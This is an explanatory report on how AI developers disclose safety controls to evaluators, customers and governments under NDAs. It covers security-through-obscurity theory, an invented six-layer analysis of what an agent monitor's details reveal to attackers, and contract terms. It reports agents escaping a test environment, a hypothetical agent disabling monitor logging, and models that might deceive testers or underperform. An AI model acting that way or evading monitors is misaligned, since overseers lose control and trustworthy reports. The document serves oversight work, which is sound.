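# How AI developers show their safety controls to outside partners under confidentiality

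## Who asks to see an AI developer's controls, and what they are shown

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use controls meant to stop people misusing their models, catch models that misbehave, and prevent the models from being stolen. Many outside organisations make decisions that depend on whether these controls work. A bank may want to let its customers use a model, and a government institute may have to judge whether a new model would help someone build a weapon. Neither can rely on a control it knows nothing about, but the developer cannot publish a full description without also helping people who want to get round the control.

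Developers deal with this mostly through confidential disclosure, in which they show selected outside bodies ("partners") safety information that the public does not get. They usually do this under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits how the recipient may use and share confidential information. Reviewers are the people at the partner who read or test the evidence and judge it. What they see varies a great deal between partners, and much of the variation comes from the decision each partner has to make.

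### The controls

Filters are the control ordinary users are most likely to run into. A separate program, called a classifier, checks each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, so the filter is a backup in case the model fails to refuse.

Monitoring works on a longer timescale. Staff and automated tools search usage records for signs of abuse that a single request might not reveal. Developers also monitor the AI agents they use internally, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says an outsider would want to know whether the monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they flag harmful behaviour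 reliably, and whether anybody follows up the flags.

Access limits determine who may use which model, and for what. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, Anthropic describes restrictions on security work that could help attackers as well as defenders, such as hunting for software vulnerabilities. Professionals can apply to use some models for legitimate work of this kind. The company gave access to its Mythos Preview model first to the launch partners of a defensive security project, and then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

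The controls also include security for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. Anthropic's page mentions per-user checks, multifactor authentication and two-party control, which means that one employee cannot access a model without a second.

The remaining controls are procedures for making decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, sets capability thresholds at which the company is supposed to add safeguards. Someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, someone has to approve its release, and employees need a way to object.

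Anyone with an ordinary account can test a filter by attacking it. But a reviewer needs logs, minutes and conversations with staff to check whether two people really have to approve access to the weights, or whether managers followed the release rule last month.

### The partners and their decisions

An enterprise customer decides whether to buy a product and which data and tasks to trust it with. It wants to know how the developer stores its data, who can read it, and what happens after a breach, and has much less use for a model's score on a virology test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying these systems, so a company that adopts one today may face a negligence claim later. Having independent evidence on file helps protect against such a claim. But many customers have no AI safety specialists,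 so they need evidence that an ordinary security department can understand.

Independent evaluators check whether a developer's claims are true and, in most cases, state their conclusions under their own name. METR, a nonprofit that tests models and reviews developers' arguments about risk, appears most often in the 2026 record. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot on AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers).

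Some outside evaluators help the developer rather than check it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes three functions: confirming the developer's work, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The third is closer to consultancy. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, took on work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right. Such work may well improve safety, but it gives customers and regulators little assurance.

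Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), must assess how a new model could affect public safety and national security, often before its release. Developers cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company was among the first to enter voluntary agreements with both. The institutes need early access to the model and enough information about its safeguards to attack them properly. They can also contribute their own knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside testing is particularly helpful in classified fields, where a developer may lack the data and expertise. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes' testing with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

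Auditors ask whether a company followed a law, a standard or its own policy, so they want records of what the company did as much as tests of its model. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

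Insurers have to price the risk or decline it, and Brundage and colleagues report that some now exclude AI-related harms altogether. An insurer needs standardised, quantified evidence to compare companies, and probably cares little how a filter works inside. Brundage and colleagues also point out that early cyber insurance struggled until standard security assessments gave insurers usable data.

Of all the outside partners, a rival developer is best able to understand a safeguard and best placed to profit from it. A description of an attack may be enough for the rival to decide whether a weakness found elsewhere exists in its own systems, but it needs to see some of the design to decide whether another company's defence is worth adopting. OpenAI and Anthropic have run safety assessments of each other's systems, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum share information on risks. Anthropic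 says the Forum announced plans in 2026 to extend that sharing to a broader range of outside bodies.

### Four routes of disclosure

Developers reach these partners through public documents, documents released on request under an NDA, expert review of full documents, and hands-on testing.

Public documents contain the fewest sensitive details because anyone can read them. They include system cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results at release. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose given its controls. It resembles a safety case, which is used in aviation and nuclear power and gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers often redact such documents, removing passages from the public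 version that certain readers may see in full.

Developers share some ready-made documents only with people who ask for them and sign an NDA. The usual example is an attestation report, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant reports on an organisation's controls. Enterprise customers mostly get their evidence this way. This takes the developer little work because every customer receives the same text, but the customer has to trust the accountant's choice of what to examine.

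Expert reviewers examine the developer's reasoning more closely. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic had shared the unredacted report and other materials. METR summarised the argument and the redactions for the public version, then assessed, among other things, whether the report gave adequate information. Reviewers doing this kind of work identify what the developer claims, which test results support the claim, what the developer has assumed without saying so, and when its conclusion would no longer hold. However, the Frontier Model Forum concedes that a review of methods on paper cannot catch implementation errors that emerge only when somebody runs the tests.

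Hands-on testing can catch some of those errors. Most outside testers have so far worked through an API, the interface by which software sends requests to a model, and have seen nothing inside the company. Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments, in which evaluators get employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, typically at the developer's offices. In the first of these, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October METR announced the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found novel vulnerabilities. Neither team could plausibly have found them by reading a description of the monitors.

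Outside evaluators who work at a developer's offices may still have limited access. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, investigating how its agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the two groups could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Anthropic has since given METR broader access. Reuters reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrower arrangement with Anthropic and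 is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

The amount of detail varies within a route as well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, lay out three levels of disclosure about safeguards, and a filter makes a convenient example:

- At the minimal level, evaluators learn that the filter exists, and what types of incident and known vulnerabilities the developer tracks.
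- At the substantial level they get its architecture, the threshold at which it blocks, and figures for its performance, such as how much harmful content it catches and how often it blocks something harmless.
- At the comprehensive level they can test the classifier directly, and may see the adversarial prompts that the developer used in safety training.

An evaluator at the minimal level can report little more than the developer's claim to have a filter. An evaluator who has the figures can look for gaps in coverage, and one who has the classifier can test those gaps. Each step also increases the risk to the developer, because material that helps an evaluator test the filter more effectively would also help an attacker.

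### Why public information does not settle the matter

Developers keep such details out of public documents for two main reasons. Attackers could use a precise account of a safeguard to defeat it, and competitors could copy methods and designs that the developer paid to work out.

Brundage and colleagues accept both reasons and base their case for auditing on them. If much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential, calls for transparency can make only some of it public. They think companies could and should publish more than they do. But published material, such as a system card with excellent scores, rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether the result holds under other conditions, or whether the company softened or left out unfavourable findings.

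They also expect the gap to widen. Companies may use some of their most dangerous systems only internally, or offer them to only a few customers, so the public cannot test them. Criminals and states already misuse AI, which pushes developers to publish less. Several withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Systems with many interacting models are harder to understand from their final outputs. A capable model might also deceive its testers or deliberately perform badly.

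Some of the 2026 paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so one should expect them to find assessments necessary. METR's experience with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives independent reason to take the argument seriously. One section of that report argued that the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research and development was very low. In its original review, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that the public saw only in summary, including internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of accelerating research and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had seen some of the underlying evidence through other work with the company.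 A reader with only the published text could notice that the evidence was missing, but could not tell whether it would have adequately supported the conclusion.

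## Which details of a control need to stay secret

Developers say they withhold details of their controls because attackers could use that information. Security engineers have distrusted this argument for well over a century, because a defence that depends on secrecy can fail once someone learns how it works. But they have found cases where secrecy helps, and some AI controls look similar to those cases.

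### The case for open design

The open-design tradition began with military codes. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use indefinitely. Four are practical: the cipher should be unbreakable in practice, work over the telegraph, be easy to use, and need only one person to carry and operate it. The other two concern secrecy. The system itself must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The key, a piece of information the correspondents agree on in advance, must be one they can remember without notes and change whenever they like.

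Kerckhoffs used "system" to mean the physical parts, such as tables, codebooks and machines. He thought these could leak even without corrupt clerks. If many people carry the apparatus, any battle that one of them fights in may expose it, so an army can trust a secret system only to its most senior commanders. He notes that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole General Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

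Kerckhoffs considered the ability to change keys essential, but warned against counting on it during a long campaign. Some officers thought a weak cipher was good enough, because most orders matter for only a few hours and the army could always change the key. He replied that an enemy who solves one message can immediately read every other message that uses the same key.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system". His work also shows why having many possible keys doesn't make a weak design secure. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Yet an intercepted English message of about 50 letters usually has only one plausible reading.

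Under Shannon's version of Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer should design a filter on the assumption that attackers know how it works, but can still keep the description private. Kerckhoffs went further and wanted the French army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the rule to computers in a 1975 paper. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces part of it for a university course. They argued that protection should depend on keys and passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole design. Reviewers could then examine the mechanism without compromising it, and sceptical users could check that it met their needs. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. Bellovin and Bush add another reason from cryptography, where open analysis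 has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that the designers missed.

This is still standard advice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to General Server Security* (Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008) includes open design among its principles, stating that security should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components.

### When secrecy helps

Saltzer and Schroeder noted in a footnote that people used to military security generally accepted that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance, but some still wanted to keep its design secret. They thought secrecy would make an attack harder and, above all, increase the attacker's risk of detection. Guidance from NIST (2022) on engineering trustworthy systems includes a similar principle, that designers should make a system hard to discover and observe because attackers use what they observe to plan.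 CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, accepts that obscurity often works but warns vendors not to make it their main protection.

These positions are mostly compatible. A control should work even if its details become known, but keeping them secret may still be worthwhile. The remaining question is when the benefits of secrecy justify its drawbacks.

The best-known attempt to work out which security details should stay secret is *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), by Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy adviser in the Clinton administration. Swire contrasts a pit covered with leaves with a hidden camera. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will walk round it next time. The defender can restore the surprise by digging several pits or by moving them unpredictably. An intruder can pass a hidden camera many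 times without learning where it is, unless the defender reveals its location, for instance by publishing the pictures.

The value of secrecy depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they share it. Attackers can probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption repeatedly and with little effort, so their designs don't stay secret for long. Surveillance methods stay secret for longer.

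Swire later built a fuller model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. It weighs how much a disclosure would help attackers against how much it would help defenders, which gives four cases:

- In the open source case, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, so publication makes sense.
- In the military case, attackers gain and defenders don't, so secrecy makes sense.
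- In the information sharing case, both gain a lot, and the defender would like to tell its friends without telling anyone else.
- In the public domain case, neither gains much, usually because the information is already out.

Publication helps defenders most when many outsiders run the system and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to fix it. An army can tell only its own people about a flaw and order them to fix it. An AI developer is in a similar position with its own filter, because it runs the only copy and can change it for every user at once. However, rival developers with similar filters could learn from a disclosure, and outside reviewers could find flaws. The developer knows who they are and can tell them privately. Confidential disclosure therefore fits Swire's information sharing case, at least when the partner can do something useful with what it learns.

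The model is reliable only if its estimates are accurate. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that it's harder to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt than Swire allowed, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Attackers may need only enough information to start, and can work out the rest by trying. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make, and said surveillance seemed the one clear case for secrecy.

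Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's whole comparison of computers with physical places. People may not notice a hacked computer the way they notice a stolen chair. This is a problem for developers that rely on replaceable secrets, because they can only replace a leaked secret if they know about the leak.

There is also reason to distrust the party making the estimate. In his 2001 draft, Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society. He later treated security and competition as two largely independent influences on disclosure, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. For example, a cheap way of training a classifier might be valuable to a rival but useless to a criminal. A reviewer who finds a redaction should ask whether the developer is worried about security or competition.

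### Which secrets an AI developer can replace

Some AI controls fit the open-design tradition well. One example is the rule that no employee can access a model's weights without a second employee. Publishing this rule does the developer very little harm, because a thief who reads it still has to get past two people, and the company can cancel stolen credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended this arrangement, and pointed to bank safe-deposit boxes that need two keys.

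Classifiers and monitors are harder cases because their secrets aren't much like cryptographic keys. A good key is random and easy to replace, and an attacker can't learn anything about the new key from the old one.

A classifier's threshold only partly fits this description. The developer can change it in minutes, but a stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests and a looser one lets more harmful requests through. The useful range is therefore probably narrow, and anyone who knew the old value can roughly guess the new one. A filter on a public product is also more like Swire's pit than his camera, since anyone with an account can learn something from how it responds.

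A monitor's instructions take longer to replace. If the monitor is a language model, its instructions may be ordinary text that an engineer could rewrite in an afternoon, but the developer would then have to test whether the new version still catches what the old one caught. The new text would probably also resemble the old text because it serves the same purpose, so a leaked copy of the old text would still be of some use to someone trying to evade the monitor.

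A developer can't replace a leaked list of known gaps the way it would replace a leaked key. It has to repair the gaps, and if that takes three months, the list is useful to an attacker for three months. Kerckhoffs worried about armies that failed to change their keys in the middle of a campaign, but a developer may have no replacement ready for a control with a known gap.

One argument for openness is also weaker for AI controls, because reviewers would probably learn less from a classifier's published internals than cryptographers learn from a published cipher. In its 2022 guidance, NIST asks for protective mechanisms small and simple enough for an assessor to gain adequate confidence in them, but neural networks are neither small nor simple. Nobody can read a classifier's weights and confirm that it will work in every case. Reviewers need measurements and a chance to run their own tests,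 and a developer can provide both without publicly disclosing how the classifier works.

### A coding monitor in six layers

Considering each part of a control separately is more useful than treating disclosure as all or nothing, as much of the argument about secrecy does. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, criticized Swire's article for treating it that way, pointing out that supporters of disclosure don't want to disclose everything.

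Suppose a developer monitors the coding sessions of its employees and internal AI agents. A separate model reads the records of 90% of sessions after they end and scores each one for signs of sabotage or theft. A person looks at every session that scores above a cutoff. The monitor catches 80 of every 100 harmful sessions that staff plant as tests and wrongly flags 1 in 200 harmless ones. The attacker could be a dishonest employee, an outsider with a stolen account, or an agent that pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

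The example and its figures are invented, and the times in the last column are rough guesses.

| What the developer could disclose | What a reviewer learns | What an attacker gains | How fast the developer could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the monitor exists | There is something to ask about, but no evidence that it works | Almost nothing, and some attackers may give up | It can't, short of switching the monitor off |
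| Its purpose | Whether the developer's risk argument relies on it, and which harms need another control | A rough idea of what attracts attention | Months, because the underlying risks change slowly |
| Its architecture | Whether a monitored employee could switch it off, and whether a warning would come too late | Knowledge of which people and systems the monitor depends on | Weeks to months |
| Its coverage and measured performance | How much protection it provides | The odds of detection, and from a detailed breakdown the weakest areas | Weeks, and only by improving the monitor |
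| Its exact settings | Whether the monitor in use is the one that staff tested | A way to predict its verdicts | Minutes for the cut-off, days for the instructions |
| Its known gaps | Where the developer's claims stop, and how hard it has looked for problems | A guide to what nobody is watching | As long as each repair takes |

The developer loses little by publishing the monitor's existence and purpose, because most employees would learn of them anyway. Agents might too, since they may be able to search the web, and public documents often end up in the training data of later models. The developer therefore has reason to be careful about publishing the more detailed layers, which could inform the systems that the monitor watches.

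Kerckhoffs's argument applies most directly to the architecture. Many engineers have to know it, some of them will leave, and the developer can't rebuild the system each time one does. The developer should therefore assume that a determined attacker will learn the architecture, and make sure that the monitor works even then. After that, the developer can publish an outline. Reviewers need more detail, because small facts about the architecture can matter a lot. In this example, the monitor reads sessions only after they end, so it can't stop damage that takes effect immediately.

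How sensitive performance data is depends mostly on its level of detail. An attacker who learns that a control catches 80% of misconduct overall knows the odds of being caught but not how to improve them. A breakdown by type of misconduct might show that the control catches 95% of one type and 40% of another, and the attacker could then choose the second. A reviewer needs the same breakdown because an average can hide a failure on the type of misconduct that would do the most harm.

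Reviewers can often do without a copy of the monitor's exact settings, which seem to be the most secret part of the system. They can submit their own test sessions and see which ones the monitor flags. They would still want some proof that the developer hadn't tightened the settings just for the test, which an inspection at the developer's offices could provide.

Known gaps are the hardest case because reviewers and attackers both want them more than any other item on the list, and the developer may need months to fix them. Wilkins, in *Obscurity is the only security*, supports obscurity as a layer of defence but still wants auditors to have the details so they can spend their time looking for new weaknesses. That seems right for known gaps. The developer should show reviewers the current list of gaps, keep it out of public documents, and publish each gap once it has fixed it.

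Keeping the list of known gaps secret helps only with gaps that attackers haven't already found. METR found previously unknown vulnerabilities in its exercise at Anthropic, so a developer's own list can be far from complete. A determined insider might find some of the same gaps. This is probably the best reason to show the list to an outsider, who can point out what is missing.

The monitor does have one advantage over a public filter, because it works more like Swire's hidden camera. If employees and agents never see their scores, they may learn little even from repeated attempts. But the developer reveals something about the monitor each time it acts on a flag, and reveals more if it publishes a detailed account of the incident.

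### Where published accounts stop

Anthropic's documents show that it shares some details of its safeguards with the public and others only with its reviewers. Its Transparency Hub names the measures that protect model weights, such as two-party control, and explains what they are for and roughly how they work. Readers can't learn from the names alone how many people have access or how often staff make exceptions, and a reviewer would want to know both.

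Anthropic has published a much fuller argument about sabotage by its models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the capabilities and behaviour of Claude Opus 4 and the formal and informal safeguards around it. They concluded that the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". They found their general evidence reassuring but insufficient, so they also analysed the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one.

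The public report gives its conclusion and argument but only part of the evidence. An internal team and METR reviewed the work and saw evidence that the report leaves out. Both endorsed the report's estimate of the risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. Anthropic published both reviews, and Bowman and colleagues listed some possible improvements in an appendix, although they didn't agree with every criticism.

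This is a sensible place to draw the line in principle. Admitting that an argument is weak helps readers a great deal, and helps attackers much less than a list of unmonitored systems would. The delay in publication may also have helped. The report appeared at the end of October but described the risks as they stood that summer, so a developer could have changed its thresholds and fixed some gaps before publication. Delay does much less to protect an architecture, which may stay the same for years.

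METR found the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report inadequately supported. The public had a description of the evidence but not the measurements. Anthropic also removed five passages from a 2026 report, but a summary can hide as much as a redaction, and what it leaves out is harder to notice because nothing marks the omission.

Some developers disclose less when the subject is weapons, and withhold the accounts of possible misuse that Brundage and colleagues mention. These accounts describe threats rather than controls, and there are obvious reasons to keep them private. But without them, readers don't know exactly what a filter is supposed to stop. Even a published catch rate is hard to interpret, because nobody outside can tell whether the developer tested the filter on the requests that matter most.

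## What the non-disclosure agreements say

Developers and evaluators rarely publish the contracts that give evaluators access to confidential material. Brundage and colleagues write that these contracts are typically bespoke, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. But OpenAI published some of its contract wording in November 2025, and METR has described its terms with several companies, so outsiders know fairly precisely what some evaluators have agreed to.

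### Why the contract comes first

An NDA usually defines the confidential information, limits what the recipient may do with it, lists exceptions, sets how long the obligations last, and provides remedies for a breach. The exceptions normally cover information that the recipient already had, got lawfully from someone else, or could have found publicly. The usual remedies are damages and a court order against further disclosure, but neither can make a leaked design secret again.

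In a 1962 paper on invention, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. This problem, now known as Arrow's information paradox, also applies to reviewers, even though they aren't normally buying anything. A reviewer can't judge a filter without details such as its error rates, and the developer can't take those details back if the meeting goes badly. If the reviewer signs an NDA first, the developer can show her the details and still limit what she does with them.

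Evaluators have to promise confidentiality before they know what they'll find, so they can't tell how much their silence might harm the public. The terms on publication therefore matter to them at least as much as the definition of a secret. Customers have less to worry about, since they often accept a standard NDA with a click and don't intend to publish anything.

### OpenAI's clauses

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) ends with excerpts, which the company calls illustrative, from its agreements with outside assessors who test models before release. Two excerpts use the term "Supplier" for the assessor, while another uses "Receiving Party" and "Researcher". The excerpts therefore seem to come from at least two templates, so a given assessor may have agreed to only some of these terms.

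The supplier excerpts define confidential information broadly, to include anything about OpenAI's business, finances, products, customers, technology or research that the assessor receives or gets access to in connection with the work. Nobody has to mark the information as confidential, so an engineer's casual remark could count.

The definition also includes the assessor's own work product, which presumably means its notes, scores and draft report. It covers the terms of the agreement too, so an assessor might not be free to explain why it can't discuss something. OpenAI loosened that restriction a little by publishing the excerpts, because the contract exempts information that becomes public through no fault of the assessor.

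The assessor may use confidential information only to perform its services for OpenAI. Read literally, this bars an assessor who learns of a weakness in OpenAI's filter from using that knowledge to check another company's filter for the same weakness. The assessor must also take reasonable steps to keep the information secure.

A separate clause covers non-public models, meaning any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released by the date the assessor wants to publish. Everything such a model writes is confidential, and so is any work product the assessor creates using it.

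Assessors may still use their work for non-commercial research, teaching and academic publication. They need OpenAI's written permission before disclosing confidential information, and they must submit the text for OpenAI's review and written approval before publishing it. Since the results are confidential, assessors can publish very little without OpenAI's agreement.

OpenAI says in its blog post that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The published clause gives no grounds for refusal and no deadline for a reply. An assessor whose contract contained only this wording would have to trust OpenAI to keep to those two grounds. Even the accuracy check could cause trouble, because a developer and an evaluator may honestly disagree about whether a test result is misleading.

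The researcher excerpt is less restrictive in some ways. Its duty of confidentiality ends two years after each disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the recipient must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. In US law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A monitor's instructions or an unusual way of training a classifier would probably qualify. An embarrassing test result fits the definition less well, though a developer could argue that knowing about its failures would show rivals which approaches to avoid.

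That excerpt also exempts information that the recipient develops independently, but only if the people who develop it never had access to OpenAI's confidential material. Someone who first saw a weakness in the confidential work therefore could not discuss it freely, though a colleague without that access could if they found the same weakness in the public product.

The recipient may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but it must try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment or a protective order, and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

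### An unfavourable finding before and after release

Suppose an assessor tests an unreleased coding agent and finds that in 12 of 200 runs the agent switches off the logging that its monitor relies on. The transcripts are outputs of a non-public model and the count is the assessor's work product, so both are confidential. The assessor can tell OpenAI but needs written approval to tell anyone else. If OpenAI refuses or doesn't answer, the excerpts give the assessor no right to publish the finding or to disclose that it asked for approval.

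OpenAI gives assessors early checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through development) and sometimes versions with fewer safeguards. It may never release those versions, and if it doesn't, transcripts from them stay confidential even after the finished model is released.

The assessor could repeat the 200 runs on the public version. Under the researcher excerpt, it could put the new results in a non-commercial research paper without approval. The supplier excerpts are less clear, because OpenAI might argue that the test itself was work product and that any paper using it needs approval.

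If the public model switches off its logging in 10 of the 200 new runs, readers learn about the problem, but not that OpenAI knew of it before release. If the model never switches off its logging in those runs, readers don't learn that there was ever a problem to fix. In both cases, the assessor can't publish the evidence about how OpenAI handled the original warning.

After two years, an assessor under the researcher terms could publish the original figures, unless OpenAI claimed them as a trade secret. Few people would still be using the model by then, but the figures might show whether OpenAI's statements at the time were honest.

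A lawsuit could force the assessor to disclose its results sooner. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over incidents that the state's attorney general describes as a loss of control. If a court in such a case ordered the assessor to hand over its results, the researcher excerpt would allow it to comply. But this exception applies only when the law requires disclosure, so an assessor that volunteered its results to the attorney general couldn't rely on it.

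### Who can stop publication

Publication terms have varied a lot, even between agreements that METR signed in the same year. The table compares OpenAI's excerpts with the terms that METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, have described. The first of these terms appear in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| Agreement | Could the developer block publication? | What could it remove? | What could the evaluator tell readers about this? |
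|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published excerpts, November 2025 | Yes, because publication needed its written approval | Any confidential information, including the evaluator's results | The excerpts grant no right to disclose a refusal |
| Anthropic and METR, March 2026 | Yes, through a general veto | Sensitive information | Whether there were redactions, and that the review was under way |
| METR's pilot with four developers, early 2026 | No, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information | Its own non-public information | Any redaction that METR thought highly relevant to its conclusions |
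| Anthropic and METR, November 2026 | METR describes only a right to redact | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Apollo describes only a right to request redactions | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

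In March, Anthropic's mutual NDA with METR gave it a veto over publication. METR says the veto existed because the two were still piloting the process. Anthropic doesn't seem to have used it aggressively. During publication review, METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed the scale and training of its new model. METR says this was the only redaction and that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. It wants future publication reviews to cover only redactions, without a general veto.

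Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This concession is modest, but it makes a veto much harder to use quietly, because outsiders would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared.

In the four-company pilot, the companies had no right to approve METR's public report, but METR showed them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. Any company could have left earlier without the public learning that it had taken part. METR wrote a private report for each company before asking which non-public information it could use, so a company could apparently read the findings about itself and then decide whether to stay.

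METR also gave the companies considerable leeway over redactions. It flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it removed a number of interesting supporting details without marking them. METR says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting conspicuous comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

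Even without a veto, a developer can redact much of an evaluator's evidence. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what it had agreed to remove. The same rights applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

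Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about conversations with OpenAI staff. According to the terms Zvi quotes, Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was offline for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as a log before publishing that. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is much better than an approval clause that lets a developer refuse in private, though OpenAI still decides whether to confirm what its employee said.

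Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, has stricter limits on some of its work. Zvi reports that it can't publicly share results about internal-only models.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set a common minimum for evaluators to ask for. Its 2025 standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), sets conditions on access, independence and transparency, and includes a checklist for disclosing whether an evaluation met them.

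Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the main conditions on independence, which are that the developer can't have organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist also includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation works for the developer or one of its direct competitors at the same time.

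The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out fuller demands on access and publication, and cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms the Forum wants. The Forum asks developers to give embedded evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. It also wants them to limit the scope of NDAs and let evaluators speak directly to developers' boards. It wants evaluators to be able to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, in which developers may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

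Neither OpenAI's published approval clause nor Anthropic's veto in March would meet that standard. Anthropic's November terms come closer, but they let Anthropic redact "any non-public information", which is broader than the letter's list, even if most of what the company removed was intellectual property.

The AI Evaluator Forum names three early adopters of the AEF-1 standard, all of them evaluators: Transluce, for a mental health evaluation; METR, for its four-company report; and SecureBio, in its published principles. All three are close to the standard's origins. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among its authors. The Forum's letter doesn't name any developer that has adopted AEF-1. Evaluators can fill in a checklist on their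 own, but they need developers to grant them access and the right to publish.

### Do these terms compromise independence?

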